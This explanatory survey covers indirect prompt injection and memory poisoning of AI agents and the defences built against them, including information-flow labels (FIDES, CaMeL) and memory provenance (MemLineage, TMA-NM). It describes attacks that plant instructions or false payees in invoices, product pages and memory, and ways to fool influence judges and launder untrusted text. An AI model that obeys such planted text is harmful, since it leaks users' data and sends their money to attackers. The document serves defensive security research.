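# Tracking untrusted data in agent memory and checking agent plans against the user's request

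## Agents, memory and instructions planted in data

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools, for instance to search the web, send an email or make a payment. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers to its user, because anyone can put up a web page or send an email. An attacker can plant instructions in such text for agents to read, a technique that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Many agents now also have memory, which is anything they store and read back later. Planted text that gets into memory can cause harm days after the agent first read it.

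Two kinds of defence try to stop agents from following instructions planted in data. One labels data by origin and keeps that label as the agent rewrites, stores and recalls the data. The other compares the agent's plan or next action with the user's request. How well either works depends on how agents handle text.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model adds the user's request to a prompt that already holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a few facts about the user's machine. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. If it produces a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling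 another tool, which can take hundreds of calls. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of tool calls it plans or has made for a task.

When the user sends a second message, the earlier messages and tool calls go into the prompt again. A web page that the agent opened near the start can therefore still be in the prompt many steps later, alongside the user's request. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process at once. Before a conversation reaches that limit, the software performs compaction, which replaces the earlier part with something shorter, typically a summary written by a model. Codex at first used an ordinary written summary. Its newer version uses a list of items that includes an encrypted one, which people cannot read to check what went into it.

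### What an agent remembers

Agents use conversation history and compaction summaries during the current session, while long-term memory persists after it ends. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide long-term memory into facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures, which are steps the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. Tampering with procedures is the most dangerous because they directly govern what the agent does.

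Agents add stored text to the prompt in different ways. Of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, Hermes inserts a snapshot of its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves passages only when the model calls a search tool. Many systems choose passages that are close in meaning to the user's new request, so an attacker who can guess the topic of a future request can word the planted text to match.

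An agent may write to memory because it reads an explicit instruction to do so, or because its standing instructions are to save whatever looks relevant. Compaction can also write to long-term memory, and some agents turn a finished task into a stored procedure. Unless the agent is obeying an explicit command, a model decides what to keep, and that model can be separate from the agent's own. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants that save memories through a tool call from those where a separate memory manager watches the conversation and saves things afterwards.

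### Why planted text can steer a model

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden line as an instruction.

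Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar fault in the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. Anyone who could whistle the right tones could exploit it, until AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. Databases have a comparable fix, a way of passing in data that the database engine can never interpret as a command. Language models have no such fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C's article concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the vulnerability. It calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges.

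Developers mark the parts of a prompt with role tags, which show whether a passage came from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely models follow these tags. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect which role the model was assigning to a passage, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they tagged a whole conversation as the user's words, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as 85% reasoning and 2% user, which showed that style had overridden the tag. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacker succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

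A label recording where data came from is a weak barrier if it exists only as text in the prompt. For the label to restrain an agent, ordinary software outside the model has to keep it and act on it.

### The Acme invoice

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) proposes one such defence, and an example adapted from it shows how memory delays the harm. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier, Acme, and keep the details for later. An attacker has changed the account number on the invoice to their own and added an instruction. Suppose it tells the agent to email the user's bank statements to an outside address. The agent saves the invoice, and nothing else happens that day. On Tuesday the attacker is no longer involved. The user makes a reasonable request, to pay the invoice from the day before, and the agent looks up the details in its memory.

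The planted instruction can change the plan. If the saved invoice's text enters the prompt while the model is planning, the agent may email the bank statements even though the user didn't ask it to. Girrens and Wang call this a delayed planning attack.

A false account number can do harm even if the agent's plan is correct. The agent looks up the invoice, reads the amount and account number, and pays as the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. This delayed execution attack uses a false value and needs no planted instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands won't detect it.

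*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) separately tests two kinds of false values. Some contradict a value the user gave earlier, so a careful system could notice the conflict. Others supply a value the user never gave. The Acme account number is of the second kind, so the agent has to get it from another source.

In computer security, a source is a place where untrusted data enters, here the invoice, and a sink is an action that can do harm, here the payment. Taint is a mark recording that data came from an untrusted source or was influenced by one. Provenance is the fuller record of where data came from and what it was derived from. When an agent stores data in memory, its taint marks must be kept between sessions. In one test case in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent stores a document on day 1 and drafts a report from it on day 4. The tracking system must save the document's taint marks in the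 first session and reload them in the second, or the document will appear untainted.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

Much of the evidence on both kinds of defence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and a team chat, with 97 user tasks across the four. The first version paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 security cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), with all the added cases in the office suite. Code inspects the simulated accounts at the end of each run to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second model as judge because the planted text might fool it too.

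The two most important measures are attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack under way. The two have to be read together. An agent can pay the right bill and leak the bank statements in the same run, which counts towards both measures. A weak agent can have a low attack success rate because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's, and a defence that blocks everything would bring both measures to zero.

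Girrens and Wang point out that AgentDojo resets the agent's state between tasks, so the agent remembers nothing it read in an earlier task. Researchers who study delayed attacks have therefore had to build their own tests.

### Attacks that reach memory

The closest match to the Acme case is a run in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026). A shopping agent opened a computer monitor's product page, where an attacker had added a forged exchange between a buyer and the shop. The agent saved a false payee to its memory file and, in a later session, put that payee on an order. The attack and the user's task both received full marks on the benchmark. This was a single run with one model, but it shows why a user might not notice the attack.

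Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, tested whether text planted on one website could make an agent misbehave on another. In their example, an agent shopping for a game-controller cover views a dishonest seller's page. Days later, while researching games on Reddit, it posts a promotional review for that seller. They ran this attack, which they call eTAMP, on about 280 pairs of tasks in sandboxed copies of shopping, forum and classified-ad sites. It succeeded in up to 32.5% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 23.4% with GPT-5.2. Both peaks occurred when the researchers also made the sites malfunction by dropping clicks and garbling typed text. On sites that worked normally, the same attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded only 3.6% of the time, though a differently worded one still succeeded 22.3% of the time on GPT-5.2.

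These rates need careful interpretation because Zou and colleagues inserted the planted text directly into the stored records, to keep the comparison controlled, and the agents reread those records in raw form, without summarising. The agents also performed poorly, with GPT-5.2 completing 17% of its tasks when no attack was present. The study shows that an instruction can reach an agent through memory despite a rule that confines the agent to the current task's website, but it is much less clear how often a more competent agent would obey the instruction.

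Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, covering the whole route from page to memory to later behaviour. Their "attack success rate" counts malicious entries written to memory, whether or not any harm follows, so it is narrower than the usual measure. This rate was 34% on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Once an entry was in memory, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives a rate for the full route of roughly 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

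Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from the design of the memory. Hermes saves more freely, and its snapshot shows the model every saved entry, whether or not the task calls for it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) likewise found that poisoning success varied substantially between memory systems. The exact figures may not generalize, because the tests used a single model and delivered some planted text in a labelled block instead of through a real tool call.

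In the same study, false facts were harder to detect than commands. PromptArmor, the best of the four injection detectors tested, caught 84% of attacks with telltale signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information.

Models also differ in how readily they save planted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues used documents to try to plant false memories about the user, and GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 meant to influence an agent's later actions. Resistance to saving false memories matters a lot because, once retrieved, they led to the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations across models. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenClaw and Claude Code. A warning in the prompt substantially reduced the number of malicious entries saved but gave limited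 protection against entries already in memory.

Researchers have also shown such attacks on products in public use. Security researcher Johann Rehberger describes his own attack on Google's Gemini in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He asked Gemini to summarise a document and then gave an ordinary reply to a follow-up question. Gemini saved false personal details to its long-term memory and later repeated one of them as the user's age. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the risk as low. In January 2026 the security company Radware described ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that stored an attacker's rules in long-term memory so that the agent followed them each time it was used. OpenAI had fixed the problem in December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account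 takeover*.

Outside the laboratory, most known attempts to plant instructions in assistants' memory are commercial. Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies over 60 days of email traffic, all meant to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts in links, often "Summarize with AI" buttons, that open an assistant with the prompt already filled in. Microsoft did not measure how often the prompts worked, but reported that results varied between assistants and over time. The method is a problem for any defence that trusts the user's messages, because the planted text arrives as a user message.

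### Judging Tuesday's payment

On Tuesday, the agent is about to send money to the account number it saved. A defence that checks where data came from would stop the payment, because the number came from a document that a stranger could have written. It would also stop payments on Acme's genuine invoices, which reach the agent by the same route. A defence that checks actions against the user's request would block the email with the bank statements but allow the payment, since the user asked the agent to pay. Requiring an action to pass both tests would stop both attacks, but it would still block the genuine invoice until someone the user trusts had vouched for the account number. Researchers disagree about whether a system should allow an action because of where its inputs came from, because it fits the request, or only when both hold.

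## The case for tracking where data came from

People who favour tracking the origin of data assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They want ordinary code to decide whether an action may run, using a record of where the action's inputs came from.

### Taking the decision away from the model

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that the weakness of role tags extends to anything a model learns from text. Any rule the model has learned for telling instructions from data depends on wording, which the attacker chooses. They state as a theorem that, for any such rule, some text has a nonzero probability of defeating it. They only sketch a proof, and they acknowledge that the result rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that attacks often succeed.

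Even a low success rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models do much better on fixed tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 with no added defence, and none succeeded. They warn against treating this as immunity, because adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading model in large-scale tests.

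*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, compares the model to a program running under an operating system. The operating system checks each request for a file or a network connection itself, so security doesn't depend on the program behaving well. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor, an idea from the 1970s. It has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, it sits between the model and the tools, so if planted text leads the model to propose a forbidden payment, the monitor blocks it.

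### Labels and how they combine

A reference monitor can base its decisions on labels attached to data. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* set out the general scheme, in which software labels each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join, and a greatest lower bound, called their meet.

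K. J. Biba's 1977 report on integrity dealt with data that might be wrong or corrupted. As Narisetty and colleagues explain it, Biba's model lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and forbids the program to write to anything above that level. Under this rule, an agent that reads a stranger's email drops to the email's level and may not make a payment.

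An agent's data needs two labels. A confidentiality label records who may receive the data, and an integrity label records how far it can be trusted to guide actions. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter confidentiality and the lower integrity:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Here c is confidentiality, i is integrity, ⊔ is join and ⊓ is meet. A summary of a secret document and a public web page is secret, because it may reveal the document, and untrusted, because the page may have shaped it. Some papers get the same result by reversing the integrity order, with "untrusted" at the top, so that confidentiality and integrity both combine by join.

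A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read anything derived from both.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find the Acme invoice and pay it in one session. The request has the label (anyone, trusted). The invoice came by email from outside, so its label is (user and Acme, untrusted). Once the invoice enters the agent's context, the whole context takes the invoice's label, and so does whatever the model writes next. When the model proposes the payment, the monitor blocks it because the call has an untrusted label and requires a trusted one.

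If the model has also obeyed the planted instruction and opened the bank statements, which only the user may read, the context's label narrows to (user, untrusted). Emailing the statements to the attacker would then break two rules, since the context is untrusted and the recipient is not a permitted reader. The monitor can stop both actions without detecting that the instruction was planted or that the account number is false.

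### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies these labels while trying to keep the agent useful. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next step, and FIDES labels its context by combining the labels of every message in it. If the planner read the invoice directly, its context would be labelled untrusted and most later actions would fail the check.

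When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES therefore stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so an email's date may stay visible while its subject and body are hidden. The planner can still use the hidden data. If a user asks it to send a colleague the three latest emails, it passes the variable straight to the messaging tool.

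Some tasks, such as writing a summary, require a model to read the hidden text. The planner sends the variable to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer comes back in a new variable that carries the combined labels of all the inputs. An instruction planted in the text can spoil the answer, for example by making the summary empty, but it can't make the isolated model send an email.

Other tasks require the planner itself to receive some information from the untrusted text. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's output to a yes or no and show the planner only that answer. A policy may then allow the answer to guide an action even though it came from untrusted text, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. The planner can also open a variable in full, but then the planner's context takes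 on the variable's label.

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the arguments (the values passed to the tool) are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. If the check fails, the tool doesn't run, and the planner receives a message and can try another way.

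In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the code of the agent loop checks each call against the policy after the planner proposes it and before the tool runs. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, wrongly write that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. The model decides which variables to open, and a poor choice can taint the context and block the user's task, but the model can't turn off the check.

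Their AgentDojo results from May 2025, which used GPT-4o, also show the effect of the check. The attack counts exclude cases they judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, and the other columns give utility without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
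| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the same checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap was 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

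The zero means only that no attack broke the policies; an attack could still have some effect. AgentDojo itself counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues discounted such cases because the policy had blocked the action or deliberately allowed it, or because the attack had only changed some text.

The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. Nobody deploying an agent has such a list of attacks. The researchers also say that the policies in these tests did not check tool arguments. Under such a policy, the planner could pay Acme's invoice without reading it, by passing the payment tool a variable that contains the attacker's account number. Blocking that number requires the stricter policy, which would also block Acme's real account number.

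### CaMeL

FIDES borrows the split between a planner and an isolated model from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025, extends this idea by finishing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of seeing "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

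Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the Acme invoice, it might be:

```
invoice = find_email("Acme invoice")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find account number and amount", invoice)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

A quarantined model with no tools reads the invoice and returns the two details. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches what CaMeL calls capabilities to every value, which record the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or refuses the call.

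The instruction to email the bank statements has no effect here, because the privileged model never reads it and the program contains no step that sends an email. The false account number does get into the program, as the value of `details.account`. The interpreter has recorded that the value came from the invoice, so a policy that requires a trusted payee will block the payment.

A taint label helps only if the policy checks it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a CaMeL-style example in which a quarantined model takes an email address from an untrusted message. The address is still tainted when it reaches the email tool, but the policy checks only the subject and body, which are clean, so the email goes out. The address in the example was correct, but the same policy would have allowed an attacker's address too.

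Because CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a model of every path it could take, then test rules against all of them. One of their rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. This check would reject the Acme program before the agent fetched the invoice, and the privileged model would receive the path that broke the rule and could try to repair the plan. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step. The method handles loops conservatively, so it may also reject some safe plans.

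A fixed program is less flexible. The format of each tool's results must be specified in advance, and the privileged model cannot revise the plan based on those results. FIDES chooses one step at a time and can open a variable if necessary, but doing so taints its context. A request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list" therefore fits FIDES better, though the policy may still block the actions that follow.

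In 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. These figures are not directly comparable with those for FIDES because the CaMeL run used a later model, OpenAI's o3.

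Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in October 2026 on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent hands out work to several others. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately. In all the remaining successes, one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted request. This is a form of laundering, which happens when a trusted component rewrites or repeats untrusted text and the record of its origin is lost. A version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data through separate channels, and keeps the labels on the data, reduced the success rate to zero. The tests used no policies on tool arguments, so they measure how well CaMeL protects the plan but not whether it would catch a false account number.

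They also measured utility on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem to lose less from having to plan without seeing the data.

### What the guarantees cover

An agent can leak information without copying it. For example, an agent might check the user's bank balance and tell Acme "we can pay now" if it is above a certain sum and "we will pay later" if it is below. Neither message contains the balance, but Acme learns something about it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, because the agent's choice of action reveals the information. An explicit flow passes on the data itself, or something computed from it.

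FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn a little about the secret data. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee as too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no action that outsiders might see. CaMeL has similar gaps. Its developers demonstrated two working leaks, one through indirect dependencies between values and one through errors that an attacker triggers.

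Untrusted data can also steer a plan without adding to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that CaMeL lets such data determine which branch of a program runs, provided that the privileged model wrote both. The risk depends on what the branches do. If the user asks the agent to pay urgent invoices at once and hold the rest for approval, an attacker can avoid the approval step by marking an invoice urgent. A policy on the payment's arguments might still block the payment. In FIDES, a planner that opens the invoice to see whether it is urgent taints its context, and every later call carries the taint.

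Both systems are designed for an attacker who controls only data. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the guarantees hold only if the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy. The labels and policies also have to be correct. Trusting the planner is in some tension with the argument for treating the model as untrusted. The checks apply to whatever the planner proposes, so a mistake by the planner cannot break a policy. The planner can still make a mistake that the policy allows, such as paying the same bill twice.

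Assigning the first label is probably the weakest point. If a user pastes in text from a web page, the system treats it as the user's own words, and the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found exploit the same trust. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data left unlabeled by mistake as trusted. The checks also don't protect the user from false text. An attacker's document can produce a misleading summary that the user acts on, without any tool call breaking a rule.

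### When everything becomes untrusted

A model mixes all its inputs, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which of them shaped a given word of the output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Opening one email from a stranger is then enough to label the agent's whole context untrusted, along with everything the agent writes afterwards. After a few such steps, the label no longer distinguishes trusted data from untrusted data, a problem *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

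In the FIDES tests, the ordinary agent with labels and checks had this problem. Its utility fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in chat. Its utility did not fall in travel, where the policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

Finer labels are the most direct remedy. FIDES and CaMeL label separate values, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests other units, such as individual messages or the website a piece of text came from. This works until a model reads the pieces together, at which point their labels merge again.

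The same paper proposes graded labels, which would estimate how much each input influenced an output. A system could remove an input, run the model again and measure how much its actions change, or researchers could try to trace the influence inside the model. With either method, the monitor would have to turn an estimate into a yes-or-no decision, and an attacker could look for text whose influence the estimate misses. Costa and colleagues describe a safer variant from earlier work, in which software selects the relevant messages and the model generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer needs only those messages' labels, because the model saw nothing else.

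Some tasks, such as paying a supplier's invoice, can't avoid untrusted data, however fine the labels are. The usual answer is endorsement, where a trusted party deliberately lets untrusted data guide an action. Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES to create Prudentia, an agent that is given the policies and can ask the user for an endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

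Endorsement carries a risk that approving single actions does not. Prudentia shows an endorsed document to the planner as trusted text. If the user endorsed the whole Acme invoice after a quick look, the hidden instruction to email the bank statements would become trusted along with the account number. Endorsing only the account number, after checking it against an earlier payment, would be much safer but would take the user more work.

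*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature on documentation, or a code change from a known maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. If Acme signed its invoices, software could detect that someone had altered the account number after Acme sent it. But a signature proves only where the invoice came from, and an attacker who had broken into Acme's billing system could sign a false one. The paper therefore recommends that a policy, not the signature alone, should determine what a signed document may be used for.

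## Keeping origin labels on what an agent remembers

The labels in FIDES and CaMeL last for one run of the agent, but anything the agent saves outlasts the run. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads Acme's invoice in an email and saves only a short note with the amount and the account number to pay. When it finds the note in memory on Tuesday, nothing connects the note to the email, so it looks like any other note the agent has written.

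This is laundering, and the attacker did nothing special to cause it. The agent read a document, summarised it and saved the summary, which is what people want from an agent with memory.

Signing the note would not help. The agent wrote it, so the signature would be valid, but it would not show what the agent was reading at the time. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) simulated this kind of attack on a memory that checked only signatures. The memory rejected entries from unknown writers but accepted the agent's summary of untrusted text, and the attack succeeded.

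*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two other routes for memory poisoning. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, which then seems to come from the tool. An attacker may also plant the same false claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

### Recording the parents of each memory

MemLineage adds a record of ancestry to the signature. Each entry includes its text, writer, time, risk level and parents, which are the earlier entries in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new entry. The writer signs the whole record, so lowering the risk level or removing a parent later invalidates the signature. NeuroTaint, the tracking system from *Ghost in the Agent*, also carries taint between sessions but does not sign its marks.

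The software also adds a fingerprint of every memory entry to a log that it can extend but not edit. Deleting an entry adds a line to the log, so an attacker can't delete one without leaving a record. When the agent retrieves an entry, the software checks the signature and the log. It drops the entry if either check fails, and otherwise shows it to the model with its risk level.

The levels are 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted data, 2 for derived from untrusted data and 3 for external. A new entry gets its level from its parents:

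trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

Here c is the new entry, p is a parent, w is the parent's weight and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore takes the highest risk level among the parents whose influence on it is above the threshold. Ouyang and Hou call the function trust, although a higher value means more risk.

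Their persistence theorem follows from this rule. If a chain of entries starts at level 2 or 3 and every link has a weight above the threshold, then the last entry is also at level 2 or 3, no matter how many sessions the chain crosses. At each link, the parent's level counts towards the maximum, so the child's level can't be lower. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights will be above the threshold, so the protection depends on how the software estimates influence.

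Ouyang and Hou propose three methods. The simplest, Coarse, gives full weight to every parent, meaning any retrieved entry or tool output the agent had in front of it when it wrote the new entry. The second asks another language model to judge how much each parent influenced the text. The third measures how much attention the agent's model paid to each parent. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't give, and Ouyang and Hou left tests of this method for later.

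Coarse can't underestimate a parent that the software has recorded, but it marks too much. A note about the user's holiday plans would get level 3 if a stranger's web page was among the retrieved entries. A judge can be more selective, but it can also be wrong, and it has to read text that the attacker may have written.

MemLineage limits the harm from excess marking by checking labels only before sensitive actions. The agent can still use an untrusted note to answer a question. If it proposes a payment, a gate checks the levels of the memory entries that match the values in the call. The gate can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entry and let the agent try again. It can also replace the value with one from a source the policy accepts for that field. If the user's company kept a trusted copy of Acme's bill, the gate could swap the false account number for the real one.

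### When influence falls below the threshold

Ouyang and Hou worked out what happens if the judge becomes less confident with each rewriting. They set the weight of link k at 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1). For five successive summaries, this gives:

| Link | Weight | Above 0.10? | Above 0.30? | Above 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | yes | yes | no |
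| 4 | 0.309 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.216 | yes | no | no |

A higher threshold weakens the defence because more parents fall below it and are not counted. At 0.30, the label survives four links and disappears at the fifth. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for five links, but by their formula any threshold below 0.216 would work. The 0.10 figure reflects the values they tried, which included none between 0.10 and 0.30.

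The decline is an assumption. Each weight reflects a comparison between an entry and only the one just before it, so a real judge might score all five links alike or fail at the first link.

When no parent's weight is above the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. In the example, the fifth summary therefore drops from level 3 to level 0 in one step, and so does everything the agent later derives from it alone. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it doesn't assume an untrusted ancestor without evidence. They also acknowledge that it is the most permissive choice for the gate, and that an attacker who gets the judge to score every parent low would defeat the defence.

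Ouyang and Hou try to protect the judge by quoting the candidate text, telling the judge to treat it as data, and limiting its length. These measures rely partly on the model respecting a boundary written in its prompt, and Ye and colleagues showed that models don't do this reliably. If the connection to the judge times out, the software assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe outcome. But under their rule a low weight can exclude the parent, so an outage could turn an untrusted note into a trusted one.

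Operators can choose a stricter mode that refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents. In the simulated tests, this mode blocked the attack that left out the untrusted parent. It also blocked an email that the user had told the agent to remember and send, because the user's entry had no parents either.

### Evidence for MemLineage

Most of the evidence comes from a simulation with no language model. Scripts played the attacker and the agent, and each attack either always succeeded or always failed. An undefended memory failed against all three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one kind, and MemLineage with Coarse weights stopped all three. These results confirm that the software follows its rules. They can't show how well a model would judge influence, because a script also supplied the judge's scores.

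The tests with real models were small. In one test, the agent summarised an untrusted document and recalled the summary in the next session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 25% of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the 95% confidence interval for MemLineage extends to 16%.

Ouyang and Hou also tried six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. AgentDojo has no memory across sessions, so these runs tested only the gate, not the record of ancestry. One of the six attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with the gate. When they set up the agent to trust instructions in tool output, all six succeeded without a defence, and the gate stopped every one.

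In the ordinary runs, the version of the gate that replaces untrusted values completed five of the six user tasks, while the undefended agent completed two. But the gate took the correct values from the benchmark's answers. A company would need a trusted source for them, such as invoice records from its bank, and many invoices have no such record.

### Fixing authority on arrival

Louck argues that a memory's authority should not depend on anything an attacker can change by having text rewritten. TMA-NM, the system Louck proposed in June 2026, sets the authority of each item when it arrives, based on the channel it came through. Data from the user or a trusted tool can support an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Data from anywhere else cannot support an action, but the agent may show it to the user along with its source.

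Anything derived from untrusted data also lacks authority, however harmless the new wording looks. The software can't track how most tools use their inputs, so it marks a tool's output as untrusted if any input to that call was untrusted. A note summarising the Acme invoice would therefore be untrusted, like the invoice itself.

One way to endorse an untrusted value is to have two independent trusted parties confirm it. They must have separate identities and administrators, and must get their data from different sources. For the Acme invoice, they might be the company's supplier register and the bank. Ten web pages repeating the attacker's number would not confirm it.

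The other way is a fresh approval from the user. It covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't substitute another account number between the approval and the payment.

Louck tested what happens if an attacker takes over the trusted parties. The attack never succeeded with one compromised party, but it succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. When the two shared an administrator, the success rate was also 67% if the software only counted parties, but zero if it checked for the shared administrator. Requiring three parties stopped an attacker who controlled two, but the user would then have to approve more legitimate actions.

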